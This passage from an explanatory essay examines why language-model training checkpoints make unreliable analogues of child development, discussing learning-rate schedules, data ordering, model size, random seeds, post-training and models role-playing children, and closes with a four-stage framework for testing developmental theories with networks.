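Measures of training progress, such as words of exposure, can mislead when treated as equivalent to a child's age. For example, a model's grammar score may keep rising between 100 million and 1 billion words of exposure while the model is trained on the same sentences again. That rise would not show that the model is still benefiting from new language, as a growing child might.

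*BabyLM Turns 3* (2025) introduced a rule that entrants must submit a checkpoint every million words of training up to 10 million, every 10 million up to 100 million, and every 100 million up to a billion, for a total of 28. If training covers all 100 million words in a model's dataset before repeating any, the 19th checkpoint comes at the end of the first pass. Researchers can compare the first 19 checkpoints with children and use the other nine to measure what repetition adds.

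BabyLM's limit of ten readings of the training text is a compromise, and the reasons for it don't show that ten is realistic for a child. *Call for Papers -- The BabyLM Challenge* (2023) set no limit, partly because small models tend to perform best after several passes. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, write that children don't get repeated exposure to their input and that hundreds of repeats would be implausible. They also wanted to reduce the advantage of teams with more computing power.

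Model size is the worst stand-in for age, and there is now direct evidence against using it. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained Pythia models in five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. On tests the models could do at all, scores began to improve at around step 1,000 (about 2 billion tokens) for every size, though the larger models ended up with higher scores.

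The best protection is to check whether a finding holds on more than one clock, as Frank did with word learning.

### When the learning rate bends the curve

Engineers change the learning rate during training according to a schedule. In a popular schedule, warmup-stable-decay, the rate rises briefly, stays constant for most of training and falls at the end. The loss barely moves for much of the constant phase, then drops steeply as the rate falls. To a developmental psychologist, this could easily look like a stable stage followed by a quick reorganisation.

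Engineers can misread a flat loss curve. *Daedalus-150M* (2026), a report on a small language model, describes a run in which the learning rate stayed constant from about step 20,000 to step 68,461. The loss hardly moved, and an observer thought training had stalled.

Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, explain the pattern by comparing the loss to a steep valley with a river at the bottom. With a high learning rate, the weights bounce between the hillsides while also moving downstream. When the rate falls, they settle near the river. The measured loss therefore has two parts, as in this invented example:

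| | Loss at the river | Extra loss from bouncing | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the constant phase | 2.70 | 0.15 | 2.85 |
| End of the constant phase | 2.50 | 0.15 | 2.65 |
| End of the decay | 2.48 | 0.02 | 2.50 |

Only 0.02 of the final drop of 0.15 is movement downstream, though the drop looks dramatic if it happens quickly. The model made most of its progress while the curve was nearly flat. The valley is a conjecture about real language models, though it fits their loss curves well. The final phase can still be useful. In a simple model that Wen and colleagues studied, it improved predictions of words that are hard to guess.

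More direct evidence comes from *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025), by ByteDance's Seed team. They averaged the weights of checkpoints from the phase with a constant learning rate, which should cancel out much of the bouncing. One large model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 54.3 to 61.6 without further training. The team also continued training a smaller model in two separate runs, one with a constant rate and one with a falling rate. Averaged checkpoints from the constant run did about as well as the model from the falling run.

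Averaging is therefore a useful control for a late jump in ability. If the averaged model already had the ability before the jump, the model didn't need new experience to acquire it. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a report on an Nvidia language model, describes using averages to track a training run of 25 trillion tokens. The gap between averaged and ordinary checkpoints narrowed substantially over the last 5 trillion tokens, as the learning rate fell. The method is less reliable early in training, when the weights change so fast that the ByteDance team sometimes made a model worse by averaging checkpoints that were far apart.

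*Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports that the benefit of lowering the learning rate tends to grow as training goes on. Subtracting a fixed amount from the curve, though simpler, therefore doesn't work.

Researchers who have enough compute should train the same model under two learning rate schedules, because a schedule can produce what looks like a developmental stage. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares three schedules, which led to nearly the same final loss and similar test scores. But the run with a long constant phase had a higher loss for most of training, then a rapid fall that the other schedules didn't produce.

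The start of training has a similar problem, because the learning rate usually begins close to zero. Pythia's later checkpoints have it too, because the learning rate followed a smooth curve throughout the run. Any two checkpoints after the warm-up therefore differ in learning rate as well as in how much text the model has processed. This affects the many Pythia studies of when abilities appear, which are also affected by scoring and the choice of time axis.

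### Shuffled text and late changes of data

Developers normally shuffle pretraining text, so a model gets much the same mixture throughout training, whereas what children hear and see changes with age. If a child and a network learn two skills in the same order, changes in experience might explain the child's order but can't explain the network's. Training a second network on the same text, arranged by the age at which children would encounter it, would test whether those changes matter.

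Towards the end of training, in a phase called mid-training, many developers switch from the original mixture to a smaller collection with more mathematics, code and other carefully chosen text. If a model suddenly gets better at mathematics at that point, the change of data is the obvious explanation, as it was for the dip in the 1986 past-tense network.

It is harder to spot that the learning rate can reverse the effect of the switch. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports more than 250 training runs that tested this. In the main experiments, a model with 630 million weights trained on 200 billion tokens of web text and then on another 21 billion tokens that included some mathematics. The amount of mathematics was the same in each comparison. The researchers either mixed it with web text over a longer period or saved it all for the end:

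| Learning rate after the first 200 billion tokens | Mathematics mixed in earlier | Mathematics saved for the end |
|---|---|---|
| Falls throughout | Lower final loss on mathematics | Higher |
| Stays constant | Higher | Lower final loss on mathematics |

A researcher who used only a falling learning rate might conclude that models learn mathematics better from earlier exposure, and suspect a critical period. With a constant rate, the same researcher would conclude the opposite. Neither result would be much evidence about the age at which a learner should start mathematics. An experiment on the timing of experience needs to vary the learning rate too, as in the table.

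The Index SLM report describes a related result. Adding more carefully chosen text in the last tenth of training gave the best score when the learning rate had stayed constant until then, but slightly lowered the score when the rate had been falling gradually.

Recent training text can also distort the test results of a single checkpoint. *Straight to Zero* (2025) reports that models fit the last part of their training text unusually closely if their learning rate stayed constant or fell only to a tenth of its peak, but not if it fell to zero. So a checkpoint may do well on a test because the model was just trained on similar text, and later training may overwrite what it learned. Testing several neighbouring checkpoints and repeating the run with the text in a different order would help.

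### Networks don't mature

Children's memory, eyesight and control of their bodies all change while they are learning, but ordinary training doesn't give a network a longer memory or a new sense. A Pythia model, for example, can process 2,048 tokens at once from its first training step, and it finishes with as many weights as it started with.

If a fixed network goes through the same sequence as children, the match shows only that a network doesn't need maturation to do so. Maturation could still play a part in children. They might reach the same sequence by another route, and a biological change could affect its timing.

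A network's fixed size can also produce something that looks like regression. In the runs by van der Wal and colleagues, accuracy fell between about steps 10,000 and 100,000 in every size except the largest, and it fell most in the smallest models. In a child, a drop like this might be the start of a U-shaped curve, followed by a reorganisation. Van der Wal and colleagues connect it to earlier work on limited capacity, in which a small model's internal representations have too few dimensions for the predictions it has to make. Training doesn't add dimensions, so a small model can't outgrow this limit. Comparing models of different sizes trained on the same text guards against mistaking a capacity limit for a stage of development.

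Researchers have built rough versions of maturation into some networks by adding units, blurring early images or penalising changes to important weights. Each of these networks needs to be compared with one that has the same experience but no built-in maturation. Even then, the result shows only how maturation would affect that network, and evidence that children mature in this way has to come from studies of children.

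### Random seeds are not children

Developers usually train a large model with only one random seed, so a study of its checkpoints is a case study of one learner. Van der Wal and colleagues used ten seeds for each of five model sizes, which gave 50 runs and more than 7,000 checkpoints.

The results are mostly reassuring, because the main phases of learning came at similar times across seeds and only two runs stood out as unusual. Both were runs of the 410-million-weight model and had sudden spikes in their loss. But someone who had trained only one of those two could not have known that it was unusual.

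Runs with similar scores still gave different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa, which measures agreement between runs beyond chance, peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then settled near 0.5 from about step 10,000. If chance agreement is 25%, a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs agree on 62.5% of answers ((0.625 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.5) and give different answers to more than a third of the questions.

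Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, followed five of the ten seeds more closely. They measured how much the seeds' predictions for the next token differed:

| Training steps | Similarity between seeds | What the models were doing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Hardly changed | Giving every token a similar probability |
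| 16 to 256 | Rose sharply | Learning how common each token is |
| 256 to 2,000 | Fell sharply | Starting to use context |
| After 2,000 | Rose slowly in larger models | Making more use of earlier text |

The smallest models never became similar again, and ended about as different from one another as they began. Yet the loss fell throughout training at every model size, so an average loss curve would not show the period when the runs diverged. Fehlauer and colleagues warn that the rising learning rate at the start of training may have affected the early phases.

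Neural networks trained with different random seeds share the same design and source of text. They are more like identical twins who hear the same conversations in a different order than like a sample of children, who differ in their genes, their families and how much people talk to them. Even with a thousand seeds, a researcher could find a highly significant difference between two training methods without learning anything about how much children vary.

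Varying only the random seed can show whether a result would recur if someone trained the same network again. To represent differences between children, researchers also need to vary the networks' experience, as Feng and colleagues did with transcripts from 20 families. The spread between networks should then match the spread between children, which is a harder test than matching their average. Shah and colleagues want researchers to treat variation as something to explain, and cite a 2026 paper by Herrick Fung and colleagues on whether differences between networks capture differences between people.

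### Post-training and pretend children

Post-training has no clear counterpart in childhood. It differs from school and upbringing in its timing. Children learn how to behave while they are still learning to talk, but a language model has already learned most of its language by the time developers train it on example answers and human ratings.

A finished chatbot has been through both pretraining and post-training, which creates problems for any comparison with a child. If the chatbot passes a test, the ability might have come from pretraining, or post-training might have made the model better at following the test's instructions. Giving the model the same questions before and after post-training helps separate these explanations, as Kouwenhoven and colleagues did with questions about false beliefs.

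Post-training also gives a chatbot a default character, usually a helpful assistant. In *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024) argue that the abilities we attribute to a model belong to the character it is playing. They used child characters to study whether a model could play someone less capable than itself.

In 1,296 trials, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 played a child aged one to six in conversation with a parent. The parent gave the child one of two false-belief tasks, one of which was a version of the story about Maxi and his chocolate. Some prompts only stated the child's age. Others first asked the model to explain, as an expert, how children's understanding of other minds changes with age. A third kind gave no age but began with about 100 turns from a real conversation with a child.

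Older characters gave more correct answers and used more complex language. GPT-4 generally followed the children's curve more closely than GPT-3.5, although it was sometimes too accurate, especially after reading a real conversation.

The same finished models played every age, so the result does not show development, even though it looks like a developmental curve. Their training data probably included a good deal about what three-year-olds get wrong, and one kind of prompt asked them to recall it before they started. Milička and colleagues correctly present the experiment as a test of role-play. Kendiukhov, however, uses results from prompts like these as evidence that a language model's learning trajectory resembles a child's. To support that claim, a researcher would need to vary the amount of training and keep the requested age fixed.

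Models told to act like children don't always imitate them well. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) compares six models told to answer as fifth-graders with real fifth-graders. The students got 69% of the questions right, while the models got between 96% and 99%.

*Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) studies simulated pupils that teachers use for practice. Each pupil has a profile of what it knows and which mistakes it should make. The study covers 130 conversations, all chosen because the pupil broke its profile at least once, so we can't use them to estimate how often this happens.

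A simulated pupil may still be useful to a trainee teacher. But *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents* (2026) notes a lack of psychometric tests for whether an agent reasons like people of a given age. Without such a test, a plausible childish answer shows little beyond the agent's ability to imitate a child.

### A four-stage framework

Even if a researcher has dealt with all these problems and a network's learning curve still matches the children's, the two might be learning in different ways. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about false-belief tasks, where similar scores don't show that children and models work out the answer in similar ways.

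In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah and colleagues set out four stages for getting from a match to an explanation. They illustrate them with a puzzle in which people choose the shape that completes a pattern:

1. **Adapt the task.** Taylor Webb and colleagues turned the shapes into digits that a language model could read, while keeping the relations between them.
2. **State the linking hypothesis.** The researcher might use the answer that the model chooses, or the surprisal of each possible answer.
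3. **Compare the model with people.** The comparison should include which puzzles they find hard and which mistakes they make, as well as their average scores.
4. **Compare models and manipulations.** The researcher changes the model, its training or the form of the puzzle to find out what the match depends on.

Choosing which measure of a model to match with a human measure remains a weak point. A newer proposal is to treat the length of the text that a reasoning model writes before answering as equivalent to a person's response time. Shah and colleagues warn that this text can misrepresent how the model reached its answer, and that longer text doesn't necessarily mean more of the kind of thinking the researcher wants to measure.

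Shah and colleagues argue that even a close match between a network's learning curve and children's developmental curve is only correlational evidence. A theory of development gains more support if it correctly predicts how changing the training data, their order or the network's design will alter the network's curve.

Chang and Bergen suggest that seeing objects helps children learn concrete nouns early. The order in which text-only models learn words fits this idea but could have many other causes. A better test would add video to the text. If the idea is right, models should learn nouns earlier relative to verbs when each word comes with the matching scene, but not when the researcher shuffles the scenes. If they learn nouns earlier in both cases, something other than the link between word and object is responsible.

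The cat and dog experiments are still one of the best examples of this approach, because the researchers checked the network's predictions on infants. Studies that compare training checkpoints with children's milestones have mostly compared learning curves without testing predictions on children.

### What a mismatch is good for

A mismatch can still be useful. If a network has plenty of suitable text and still learns in a different order from children, it may lack something that children have, and researchers can add possible missing pieces one at a time to test them. Bazin and colleagues find many faults with child-sized language models but reject pessimism about them. They hope that the people who build the models and the people who study children will work more closely together.

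Researchers need the same controls when a network fails to show a childlike pattern as when it shows one. The network might fail because of its learning rate, its size or its random seed, and then the failure would not be evidence about what children have that the network lacks.

Researchers who study networks for their own sake don't need them to resemble children. They can use checkpoints and controlled rearing to see how training shapes a network even if no child learns that way. Kendiukhov, for instance, worries about evidence that some models learn to pick up patterns from their prompts and later rely more on what is stored in their weights. If safe behaviour depended on the earlier strategy, further training might make that behaviour more brittle. This is speculative, but researchers could investigate it without studying infants.

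Researchers would still have to account for training time, the learning rate schedule and random seeds. A jump in performance caused by a falling learning rate is weak evidence of a developmental stage, but the finished model does perform better because of it. A safety team that tested only ordinary checkpoints from the phase when the learning rate is constant could therefore underestimate the finished model's abilities.
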